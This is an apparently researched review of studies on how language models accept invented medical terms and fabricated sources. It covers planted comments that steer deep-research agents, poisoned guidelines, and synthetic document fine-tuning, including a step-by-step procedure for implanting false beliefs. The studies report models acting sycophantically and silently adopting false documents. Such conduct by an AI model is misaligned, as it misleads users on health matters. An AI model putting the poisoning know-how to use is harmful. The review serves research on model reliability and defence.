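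If the cooperative reading is right and a model elaborates mainly because it takes the user's word, a hint that the user may be wrong should greatly reduce its errors. One prompt with such a hint eliminated nearly nine-tenths of GPT-5's errors. Asking directly whether a term exists should also help, and Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 6.3% of invented terms when asked that, compared with 41.6% when asked what they meant. Both results suggest that these models often have some sign that a term is doubtful but don't act on it unless the user raises the question.

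*When helpfulness backfires* reports a similar gap for requests about real drugs. The models in that study complied with illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw, so the problem is closer to sycophancy than to credulity.

Cooperation explains other results less well. A person who humours an odd question usually knows that it is odd, but the models that read about poisons seldom mentioned anything strange in their reasoning, and the toaster came to resemble a treatment in internal representations. Politeness alone also doesn't explain why five models still elaborated about 48% of the time after a warning. Cooperation seems to explain much of GPT-5's error rate and a smaller share of the older models' errors.

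Scoring each answer as either accepting or rejecting a fake can hide answers that do both. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that contained false assumptions, and scored separately whether each answer addressed the false assumption and whether it accommodated it. GPT-5 scored 88% on the first measure and 73% on the second. If both figures count whole answers, at least 61% of its answers did both. Such an answer might say that a test is unfamiliar and then advise the patient how to lower the result. It would presumably fail under Omar and colleagues' rule, but a search for hedging phrases could count it as a success.

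Keeping the false claim the same and changing who makes it separates trust from politeness more directly. Omar and colleagues have since compared hospital notes, social media posts and other formats across 20 models. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives the size of that study as 3.4 million prompts.

### Real terms as controls

A model given a cautionary prompt may elaborate less on fake terms because it has become sceptical of all terms, so a test of the prompt must also include real ones. These should be rare, because recognising "haemoglobin" doesn't show that a model can judge a medical test that rarely appears in its training data.

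| Test | Real terms for comparison |
|---|---|
| 300 patient vignettes | None, as every vignette contained a fake |
| GPT-5 follow-up | None reported |
| Trials with substituted treatments | The original treatments |
| Invented terms paired with real ones | Terms with their own Wikipedia article |
| Orthodontic questions | 55 questions with nothing invented |
| Blended terms and names | Real ones, both rare and common |

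The drop from 65% to 7.67% for GPT-5 is therefore hard to interpret. It would be an excellent result if the model still explained rare but real tests, but a much weaker one if the model had also begun to question those.

Allaf and Ozcan's counts imply that the five models hedged in 50 of 225 answers about invented things (22%), but in only 7 of 275 answers to the ordinary orthodontic questions (2.5%). This is slightly reassuring, because the models were evidently responding to something about the fakes. They may have been responding only to unfamiliar names, though, since the researchers did not choose the ordinary questions for having rare terms.

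In the older tests that included real terms, models sometimes accepted invented terms and sometimes rejected real ones. When both terms in a question were real, GPT-3.5 denied that one of them existed or gave it the wrong meaning 21.7% of the time, and Llama 2 did so 29.8% of the time. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel report these two errors together, so the rate of false rejection alone must be lower.

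Only Jung and Gonen selected real terms and names for their rarity. Their rare ones appeared at most 15 times in the 3.4 billion documents they searched, and their common ones at least 500 times. Across eight models and several kinds of question, the rate at which a model declined to describe invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with its rate for rare real things and 0.31 with its rate for common ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare things, for example by admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

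Jung and Gonen present this high correlation as an advantage, because testers can use invented terms, which are easy to produce, to study how models handle rare knowledge. It is also a reason for caution when measuring credulity, because a model with a better score on fakes will probably also decline more questions about rare real things, though not necessarily equally often. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which had the best scores on fakes among the six small models, also tended to decline more questions about common things.

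Web search gives a model another way to tell a rare disease from an invented one, since only the real disease should appear on any web pages. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often declined to describe the invented terms, probably because the search found nothing.

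## Experiments that keep the claim and change the source

Omar and colleagues published their 20-model comparison in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They put false medical claims into three kinds of text. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers' press release, mentions only nine models and a million prompts, but University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, a copy of a *Lancet* commentary, confirms the larger figures of 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.)

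Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, picked 140 false claims from posts on public forums, and checked a set of simulated cases. The basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, according to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of the study. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models still accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes, compared with 8.9% of those from Reddit. The rate for simulated cases was also low. The overall rate was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026).

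The claims differed along with the format, so the apparently large effect of format may be due to the claims instead. The Reddit posts contained well-known myths, including one about putting garlic in the rectum, and the models' training data probably included pages debunking them. The claims in the discharge notes were new and mostly sounded harmless, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. A model could reject the garlic claim and accept the milk claim regardless of format. Testing the milk claim in a Reddit post and the garlic claim in a discharge note would have separated the two explanations.

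In another part of the experiment, the researchers kept each false claim the same and presented it with ten kinds of bad argument. Adding that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight. Most of the other arguments also lowered it or made no significant difference. Only two raised it overall. One stated that an experienced senior clinician confirmed the claim, and the other warned that ignoring it could have serious medical consequences.

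The clinician's endorsement is information about a source, although an unnamed clinician is a weak one. The warning about consequences describes what is at stake, not the source, and gives no reason to think the claim is true. The effect of popularity is also hard to justify, because an unnamed crowd adds almost no evidence and acceptance should have stayed roughly the same. The models may have classified the appeal to popularity as a familiar rhetorical trick and therefore a sign of misinformation.

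Some of the authority prompts also presented the user as the authority. Reuters quotes one that begins "I'm a senior clinician and I endorse this recommendation". A model's agreement with that prompt could reflect trust in doctors, sycophancy or both.

Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion weights accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o, now an old model, had the best usable result, accepting 10.6%. One medical model accepted 0%, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

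### Who makes the claim

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) separates trust from sycophancy by attributing the same false claim to different sources. Models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They followed it somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. The models therefore showed both misplaced trust and sycophancy, but the source's apparent credibility had the larger effect.

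Most models shifted toward an answer nearly as far when a user merely said that a tool had returned it as when the tool itself did. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give a claim, even when nothing in the conversation confirms that origin. This helps anyone planting a fake disease, because inventing a university as its source takes no more effort than inventing the disease.

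Models also follow a source more often when the prompt gives it a better record of accuracy. Bayes' rule shows how much more often they should. Suppose a source answers questions with four options, is right with probability *r*, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. The likelihood ratio in favour of the option it names is then

*r* ÷ ((1 − *r*) ÷ 3) = 3*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)

A source that is right 90% of the time gives a ratio of 27. One that is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, gives a ratio of 1. One that is right 10% of the time gives a ratio of one third, so its recommendation is evidence against the option it names.

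*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared a Qwen model and a Gemma model with this standard, using nine stated accuracies from 0% to 100%. On average, both models leaned towards the named option even when they were told that the source's accuracy was at or below chance. A suggestion alone seems to have some influence, regardless of who makes it.

*When* a model discounts a poor source also matters. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), a source of high or low reliability told models how often an outcome occurs, and the models then saw 16 actual outcomes. A perfect reasoner would discount the unreliable source from the start. Gemma-3-27B initially took both sources' figures at face value. So did Qwen3-8B, but after the 16 outcomes it kept only 0.30 of the unreliable figure, compared with 0.77 of the reliable one. Qwen3-32B discounted the unreliable source a little at first and much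 more later. Late discounting offers little protection against a planted fake, because the model may never see evidence against it.

A model may also identify the more reliable source and make almost no use of that information. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested whether models could identify the more reliable of two sources and whether the sources' histories affected their final choices. For Qwen3.5-27B the effect was about 0.7 percentage points, even when it had correctly identified the more reliable source. The effect was much larger for other models that were about as good at identifying that source. Asking a model whether a website is reliable therefore poorly predicts how it will use a page from that website.

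Famous names also affect models' judgments. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with the same meaning but different publishers' names, and asked which was better. The larger models strongly preferred some publishers, and some of these preferences were sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons on health papers but only 19% on computer vision papers.

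They then used real coverage of 3,855 news events, each with one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. Swapping the publishers' names among the articles noticeably changed which ones the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any news source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. The models chose articles to recommend, which isn't the same as believing them, but an article a model passes over can't inform its answer.

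The preferences depended partly on how a name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that this uneven recognition could help impostors. A model that gives weight to a respected name needs some way to check that the name is genuine, beyond seeing it in a prompt.

### One invented article or several endorsements

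*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether the number of sources affects a model's response. The researchers took 500 medical questions with verified answers, generated a false claim to contradict each answer, and had a physician check the claims. In 1.2 million trials, a simulated user put the claims to five open models with no evidence, with an invented article in a medical journal, or with what the researchers call multiple fabricated sources.

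In half the trials, the user included the false claim in the first question. The models adopted it 1.99% of the time when it came without evidence, 2.53% with the invented article and 3.08% with multiple sources. Ping and colleagues adjusted for differences between questions and models and found that the article multiplied the odds of adoption by 1.46 and multiple sources by 2.04. We would expect this order if the models responded to the number of sources.

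In the other half, the model answered first and the user then objected. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer for the false claim.

| Model | No evidence | One invented article | Multiple fabricated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.65% | 0.45% | 0.14% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.54% | 1.57% | 1.96% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.76% | 4.56% | 6.60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.91% | 12.55% | 7.90% |
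| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 16.05% | 14.29% | 12.02% |
| All five | 8.69% | 6.63% | 5.67% |

On average, fabricated evidence made the false claim less persuasive, but the effect varied considerably between models. The invented article made Qwen2.5 more likely to accept the claim, and Mistral accepted it more often when given multiple sources than when given one.

The wording of the prompts makes it hard to attribute either result to the number of sources. For "multiple fabricated sources", the user did not cite several articles but said that several leading experts agreed and that new guidelines from an invented organisation supported the claim. Guidelines normally carry more weight than one study, so a model could have responded to the kind of evidence rather than the number of sources. The objections also differed in tone. The user with an article disagreed "respectfully", while the user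 with guidelines had to "strongly disagree", and some models may have become more careful because the user was pushier.

The models' written reasoning suggests another explanation for the reversal, which is that a model that has already answered can focus its reasoning on the objection. In the two models that Ping and colleagues examined, sentences assessing the user's claim, role or evidence made up 24.1% of the reasoning when fabricated evidence came as an objection, and 18.2% when it came with the first question. In one pair of trials on the same question, Qwen3 identified the citation as implausible when it came second. When the citation came first, the model accepted it and hallucinated an author and a study method to go with it.

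The user's job mattered in both settings. Compared with a layperson, a physician who objected had 2.62 times the odds of making a model give in. For a medical student the figure was 2.19, and for a nurse only 1.23. Surprisingly, models gave in more often to a student than to an experienced nurse, perhaps because the student's prompt cited medical coursework and the nurse's cited personal experience. If so, the models were responding to the kind of evidence that each job implied as well as to rank.

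### Copies of one report

Exact copies of a report should not make its claim more probable, and testers can check whether a model treats them this way by repeating one report word for word. Makosiewicz's contradictory stories about the invented paperweight company Xarumei could not test this, because they differed in content, style and website. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, controlled all three. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact concerning an invented person, building or other entity, and attributed the tables to invented sources. They measured how much the sources' names shifted the probability of each answer.

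The models generally preferred a government agency to a newspaper, and both to a named individual or a social media user. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. None of the sources existed, so the models were responding to the type of source rather than anything they had learned about a particular one.

Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

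- When one user's table appeared twice, the answer probabilities shifted by 30 percentage points on average, and the user's version beat the government's.
- When two users each had their own copy of the table, the shift was 34 points, again enough to reverse the preference.
- When a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version.

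Showing the table a second time therefore had a strong effect on the models, but adding a second user's name had very little. Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore their original order of preference.

The experiment forced the models to answer with a single letter, so they could not say that the sources disagreed. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models still chose one of the two facts most of the time.

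*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked models to judge claims in news reports and varied what the reports revealed about their origin. The table shows how often four models accepted a claim.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
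| Three copies and a false note that they were independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Three copies and a note that they had one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

With only one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 0% of claims, Phi-4 21% and Gemini Pro 64%. Three copies of that report should have produced the same rates. Copies from one outlet didn't change Llama 3.2's rate, but it accepted most claims when three outlets' names appeared. Both the copies and the names raised Phi-4's rate. Prompt length doesn't explain Phi-4's increase, because it still accepted 93% of claims when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

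Gemini Pro did best with exact copies, where its acceptance rate stayed fairly close to its rate for a single report. But when the three reports used different wording, it accepted every claim. It seems to have used identical wording as a clue that reports shared an origin, which anyone can remove by paraphrasing.

The two smaller models practically ignored the note about a single source, which should have been the most useful information in the experiment. Gemini Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including true ones, although it accepted most claims from a single report without it. The unlabelled reports were also single sources, so Gemini Pro's response to the note was closer to blanket scepticism than to counting sources.

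*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of records a model receives from the number of separate origins behind them. If the same text could have come from one origin or from three, even a perfect reader can't tell from the text alone whether the records are copies or independent confirmations. A model then needs outside information, such as publication dates or an agency's wire-story number. Some models make partial use of such signs. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that most of the models tested were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources.

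Repetition by a single user can also lead a model to affirm falsehoods it first rejected. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona told seven models the same 100 falsehoods up to 50 times each. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first but affirmed 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed a falsehood in only 0.08% of its replies. All seven models are now old.

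### Altered guidelines and planted comments

Omar and Klang's group has also tested whether models can choose a trustworthy document over a fake one. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 hospital cases and gave 21 models two versions of a medical guideline for each case. One version was authentic, and the other contained a single change, such as a missing drug warning, a wrong dose, an invented citation or a label marking it as out of date. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions.

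The order of the two documents influenced the models' choices more than the contents did. Models chose whichever came first 72.7% of the time. They identified the authentic guideline in 82.3% of cases when it came first and in 36.7% when it came second. In about two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the two versions as equivalent. Since the order was random, publisher, style and repetition do not explain this preference for the first document. If search results arrive in ranked order, a model with this bias will tend to endorse the top result.

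The models did respond to some signs of provenance. They chose guidelines with an out-of-date label only 11.9% of the time, compared with 39.3% for those with an invented citation and 61.7% for those with a missing warning. These rates are approximate because the paper's counts for the separate types add up to 12,002 decisions, more than the total it reports. The ordering still makes sense, since a label can be read on the page, whereas spotting a missing warning takes medical knowledge or a careful comparison. Some models described the invented citations favorably, as "additional evidence".

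A comment on a popular web page becomes part of a document that a model already uses. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied programs that run many web searches and write a report with citations. They found that for many subjects these programs keep returning to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, especially on Reddit. In a simulation that left the real web untouched, the researchers added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one such page.

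When the altered page came up in a search, between 38% and 51% of the reports mentioned the invented entity, depending on the program. One report on Mexican food near Austin called a nonexistent restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page. With whole discussion threads, the planted text made up less than 4% of what the programs retrieved, but they still mentioned the fake in 30% to 53% of such cases, so a fake can get into a report without being repeated or taking up much of the retrieved text.

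The three programs mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of the reports where its page came up, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was more sceptical about the cryptocurrency, which would be reasonable, but there were only about 16 questions per subject. Any such scepticism did not extend reliably to products people might swallow. In a separate test on 460 questions about supplements and similar compounds, an invented compound appeared in 10% of all reports and in nearly half of those where the altered page came up.

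Zhang and colleagues never moved the same recommendation to a different kind of site, so their results can't show how much Reddit's name contributed. They ran their programs on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and did not attack any commercial product. They did count citations in two commercial products, and found that pages written by users made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. This difference could come from the search system or from the model.

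Blocking every site with user-written content would stop this kind of planting. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on one program, an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they caution that the score is not very sensitive to where information comes from. Such a block also removes honest advice from people who have used a product, because it excludes a whole class of publishers without checking any particular claim.

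### When a document contradicts the model

In these experiments the model usually had to choose between claims it had just read, but it may also have an answer from training. In 2024 the benchmark *ClashEval* showed that models often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one from a document, though less often when the wrong answer was wildly implausible. The same year, Wan and colleagues studied which pages models found convincing on disputed questions. Schuster and colleagues say that work covers what evidence convinces models, but not whose. The newer experiments test whose evidence convinces models by changing only the source's name.

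Newer models still tend to follow the document. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, a Claude model, a Gemini model and two open models on several sets of questions. On all but one set, they adopted the document's answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers more often than the other models. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found a stronger tendency in a Qwen and a Llama model. On questions they could answer correctly without a document, they were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time after reading one with a wrong answer, although they were allowed to use their own knowledge.

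Giving way to a document isn't always a mistake, because the document may be newer than the model's training data, but the user needs to know about the conflict. The most common failure in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* was silent adoption, in which the model followed the document without registering any conflict. Gemini and the open models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. GPT-5.4 told the user about conflicts most often. Every model was much more likely to keep its original answer when its response mentioned the conflict.

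Supplying the right answer helps only partly. Ping and colleagues included the verified answer in the standing instructions in half of their trials. This reduced the rate at which models adopted a false claim in a first question from 3.73% to 1.34%, but the rate at which they abandoned a correct answer when a stranger later objected fell only from 7.80% to 6.30%.

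## Invented facts placed in training data

A planted fake that gets into a model's training data can affect conversations in which nobody has retrieved or pasted anything.

Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. Each time the model predicts a word, software calculates a penalty called the loss:

loss = −log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The software changes the weights slightly to make *p* higher next time. Suppose a document says that bixonimania comes from blue light, and the model gave the word "blue" a probability of 1%. The loss is 4.6, using natural logarithms. A word with the same probability in a true sentence about conjunctivitis has the same loss, because the formula has no term for truth, source or evidence.

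Truth still indirectly influences what a model learns, because true claims tend to appear in many documents and fit with one another, so learning them lowers the loss in more places. A model can also learn which claims appear in which kinds of document, which helps it predict both horoscopes and astronomy textbooks. In principle, it could learn what a hoax paper says without repeating those claims in other contexts.

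### Repetition, paraphrase and forgetting

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how a model learned invented facts step by step. They generated 120 passages about fictional things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They then resumed pretraining from saved intermediate copies of OLMo, an open model, with the passages mixed into the training data. The model received a passage once, ten times in identical form, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between encounters. They tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases in 1,800 test sentences.

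The probability rose almost immediately after each encounter, then fell as the model trained on other text. The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases of them, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. Training on identical copies of the passage produced bigger gains than training on paraphrases, but the model forgot the copies faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached similar levels.

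Chang and colleagues measured forgetting by the share of the gain that was left:

share kept = (current log *p* − log *p* before the first encounter) ÷ (peak log *p* − log *p* before the first encounter)

If log *p* rises from −6 to −5 and later falls to −5.7, the model has kept 30% of the gain. If it falls back to −6, the model has kept none, and the next encounter starts from the original level. The spacing of a claim's appearances therefore matters as well as their number. Two preprints that a crawler collected once each would produce two small increases in log *p*, probably far apart in training.

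The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model learned more from each exposure to a new fact than the 1-billion-parameter model. More pretraining did not make a model learn new facts faster.

Later experiments keep reinforcing a fact throughout training. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), software measured how well a small OLMo model had learned a set of fictional facts, then raised or lowered the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps. The model had learned the facts by the end of training, although the measurements along the way were very noisy. Earlier work summarised in *Facts in Stats* (2025) found that models could answer questions about a fact only if they had been trained on several different wordings of it.

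Models may struggle to learn a planted fake because it is new. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) gave small open models further training on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the person or place had appeared in its original training data. Models learned little about rare people and places, and nothing about several of them. Even for common ones, the improvement was brief. In one run of 100 passes through the same documents, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting the text. An invented disease would not appear in the original training data, so it should be among the hardest things to learn.

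Models can still learn rare facts. *LMEnt* (2025) compared versions of a model 20,000 training steps apart. In that interval, the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. The counts cover only that interval, so some of the rare facts may also have appeared earlier in training.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that storing numbers in a coarse four-bit format during pretraining slowed the learning of rare facts. In a test on synthetic text, the format raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 for facts seen one to four times, but by at most 0.07 for those seen 32 times or more. Facts in natural text needed more exposures than facts in synthetic text. The same two preprints could therefore slightly affect one company's model and not another's, for reasons unrelated to either company's attitude to medical evidence.

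### Forty thousand documents about one claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning gets around rarity by brute force. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere developed it as a way to control what a model believes, for example to replace its knowledge of dangerous subjects with harmless errors. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the procedure:

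1. Write a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true, and extract the key facts from it.
2. Have a language model list the kinds of document that might mention each fact, such as news articles or textbooks.
3. Have it turn each kind into ideas for specific documents, then write several documents for each idea.
4. Have it criticise and revise each document, removing leftovers such as "[Name here]" and any statement that contradicts the invented world.
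5. Train the target model on the results, usually about 40,000 documents, as if they were more pretraining text.

The revision step helped only modestly, according to a correction Wang and colleagues added in June 2025. They had first reported a very large effect, but a bug had kept the description of the invented world from the model that wrote the first drafts, which made those drafts unusually bad. Consistency between the documents mattered more than realism.

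The researchers used four tests of belief. Two were multiple-choice, and one asked open questions about the subject. In the fourth and hardest, the model read both the true and the false account and reasoned about which was more likely. Claude 3.5 Haiku and several other models came to accept a wide range of false claims, but showed less belief in them on the fourth test as the claims became less plausible.

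Different tests sometimes gave conflicting results. After training on documents which stated that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the cube to solve a physics problem, but when given descriptions of both laws, it picked the right one. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of this work, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. On that view, asking whether a model "really" believes in a fake disease may be a mistake, but one can still ask whether it would mention the disease to a patient and whether it would defend the diagnosis if the patient objected.

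Most of the claims were falsehoods about real things. An exception was MakeMake II, a dwarf planet that astronomers had supposedly discovered in 2024. Wang and colleagues classed it as egregiously false, alongside the claim that arithmetic gives different answers in different places, though the discovery of a dwarf planet seems less implausible.

### How well the claims held up

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the method much more rigorously. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and looked for three signs of deep belief.

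The first test was whether the model used the claim in other tasks. A model trained on documents that gave 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes (350°F is usual) might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery's kitchen, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The second test was whether the model kept to the claim when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false, asked it to find errors in text that repeated the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns. The third test was whether the model's internal activity for the claim looked like its activity for true statements.

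The table shows how the results depended on plausibility. The last column comes from a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, in which the researchers trained a probe specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from truths.

| Kind of claim | Example | Held when challenged | Probe could tell it from a truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
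| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

Putting the same claims in the prompt produced similar behaviour in ordinary tasks, but the model often gave them up when challenged. The fine-tuned models sometimes tried to persuade Claude that the claims were true instead, citing details from the invented world. When a fine-tuned Qwen model reasoned at greater length, it changed its answer in 10% of cases or fewer, and on the plausible claims it was more likely to change from true to false. Larger models accepted the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Slocum and colleagues note that developers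 could train later ones to question their own beliefs.

An invented disease most resembles the first row, since nothing in a model's training data contradicts it. But that row is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the false versions were already more plausible to the original model than the truth. The true events were surprising news stories, and in the false versions the surprise often had not happened. The results for Roman concrete are probably a better guide, since a fake disease also sounds technical and breaks no law of nature.

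The method also makes a claim too prominent in the model. A model that had learned false details about the drug Relyvrio brought it up when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training on a narrow subject biases a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. Slocum and colleagues reduced the effect by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting every false document with a tag. An invented fact scattered through a normal training set would be much less conspicuous.

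*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on false claims that contradict what it has already learned can induce misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that goes beyond the false claims. A fake disease seems less likely to cause this, because it contradicts nothing the model has learned.

### The story outlasts the number

Tian and Rizoiu, who trained models on false capital cities, also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 with lighting them deliberately. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires.

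In 15 of 36 answers, the model said that there had been arrests for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false answers. Only seven of those answers gave the figure 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13.

Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages described "arrests for arson", the model repeated the false story in 58.3% of responses with the correct number, 24, and in 66.7% with 183. When the passages described charges, the model never repeated the story, regardless of the number.

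Searching a chatbot's answers for an exact planted figure, such as bixonimania's one case in 90,000 people, is a good way to detect text it has just retrieved. The same search would miss the fake if a model learned about the disease in training and retained the story about screens and sore eyelids but not the figure, which could easily happen.

Models also do not reliably forget a learned falsehood during further training. In one of the experiments with capital cities, further training on text that left out the affected countries raised the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, saw models forget quickly, perhaps because those models were trained on each fact at most ten times, while the models in the main capitals experiment were trained on up to 1,000 false statements per country.

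Training on the correct capitals restored the correct answers. But when the false statements had replaced the true ones, the repaired models scored only 10.8% in the card game that depended on the same facts, where guessing gives 12.5%. Models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they normally would on the web, the repaired models scored 82.7%. The 10.8% result comes from three runs of one model, so it is best treated as a reason not to check a repair with direct questions alone.

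### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether labeling synthetic documents as fake would keep language models from believing them. They put a disclaimer at the top of every document saying that someone had written it to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed which parts were wrong. Both versions weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", did no better.

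When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it cited the disclaimer and identified them as false. During training, it either failed to use this ability or used it and absorbed the claims anyway. The original Llama model also rated many of the documents without disclaimers as obviously machine-written, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

The researchers did prevent belief by turning the documents into conversations, each beginning with an instruction that the following facts were false and that the model must act as if they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the trained model no longer showed the false beliefs. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document, without the conversation format, reduced belief but did not fully prevent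 it.

The wording of a denial may matter too. LessWrong user gabeorosan ran small experiments after reading a paper on "negation neglect", the tendency to learn a claim despite being told that it is false. A flat statement that the document was false made little difference. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny the claim, lowered belief significantly. gabeorosan suggests that these framings look more like text already in the model's training data. That is plausible, since the web contains a great deal of labelled fiction and very few articles that begin by saying they are false, but the evidence comes from one person's informal tests.

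A marker can also increase belief if training has given it that meaning. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents about many false facts. Each document began with its fact inside a tag. The models then treated new facts in the same tag somewhat as if they had learned them in training, and the effect grew with the number of facts they were trained on.

The bixonimania preprints would probably have been worse than the labelled documents in these experiments at keeping a model from believing the false claims. The disease is plausible, and labels had little effect on plausible claims. A model in pretraining also predicts a document from beginning to end, so it would have trained on the first preprint's abstract before reaching the admission in the results section. The disclaimers that failed for Slocum and colleagues came before the false claims.

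The jokes might do more than the admission to keep a model from treating the disease as real. Starfleet Academy and *The Simpsons* are signs of fiction that will have appeared many times in a model's training data. News coverage of the hoax since April 2026 is more useful still, because it quotes experts who say that the disease does not exist, and there is far more of it. Nobody has tested either effect with this disease. In any case, an author who plants a fake should write the admission for human readers and not rely on it to stop a model from learning the claim.

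Osmanovic Thunström's invented university may not have made the invented facts more believable to models. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none, and found no difference in what the model believed. Replacing technical language with everyday language did lower belief on some tests, but this changed more of the text, so the result is harder to interpret.

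### How much false text it takes

Two findings from 2025 have encouraged the idea that a tiny amount of bad data is enough to change a model's behavior. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that replacing 0.001% of a model's training text with vaccine misinformation made it more likely to produce harmful medical statements. Later that year, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents could give a model a simple backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger.

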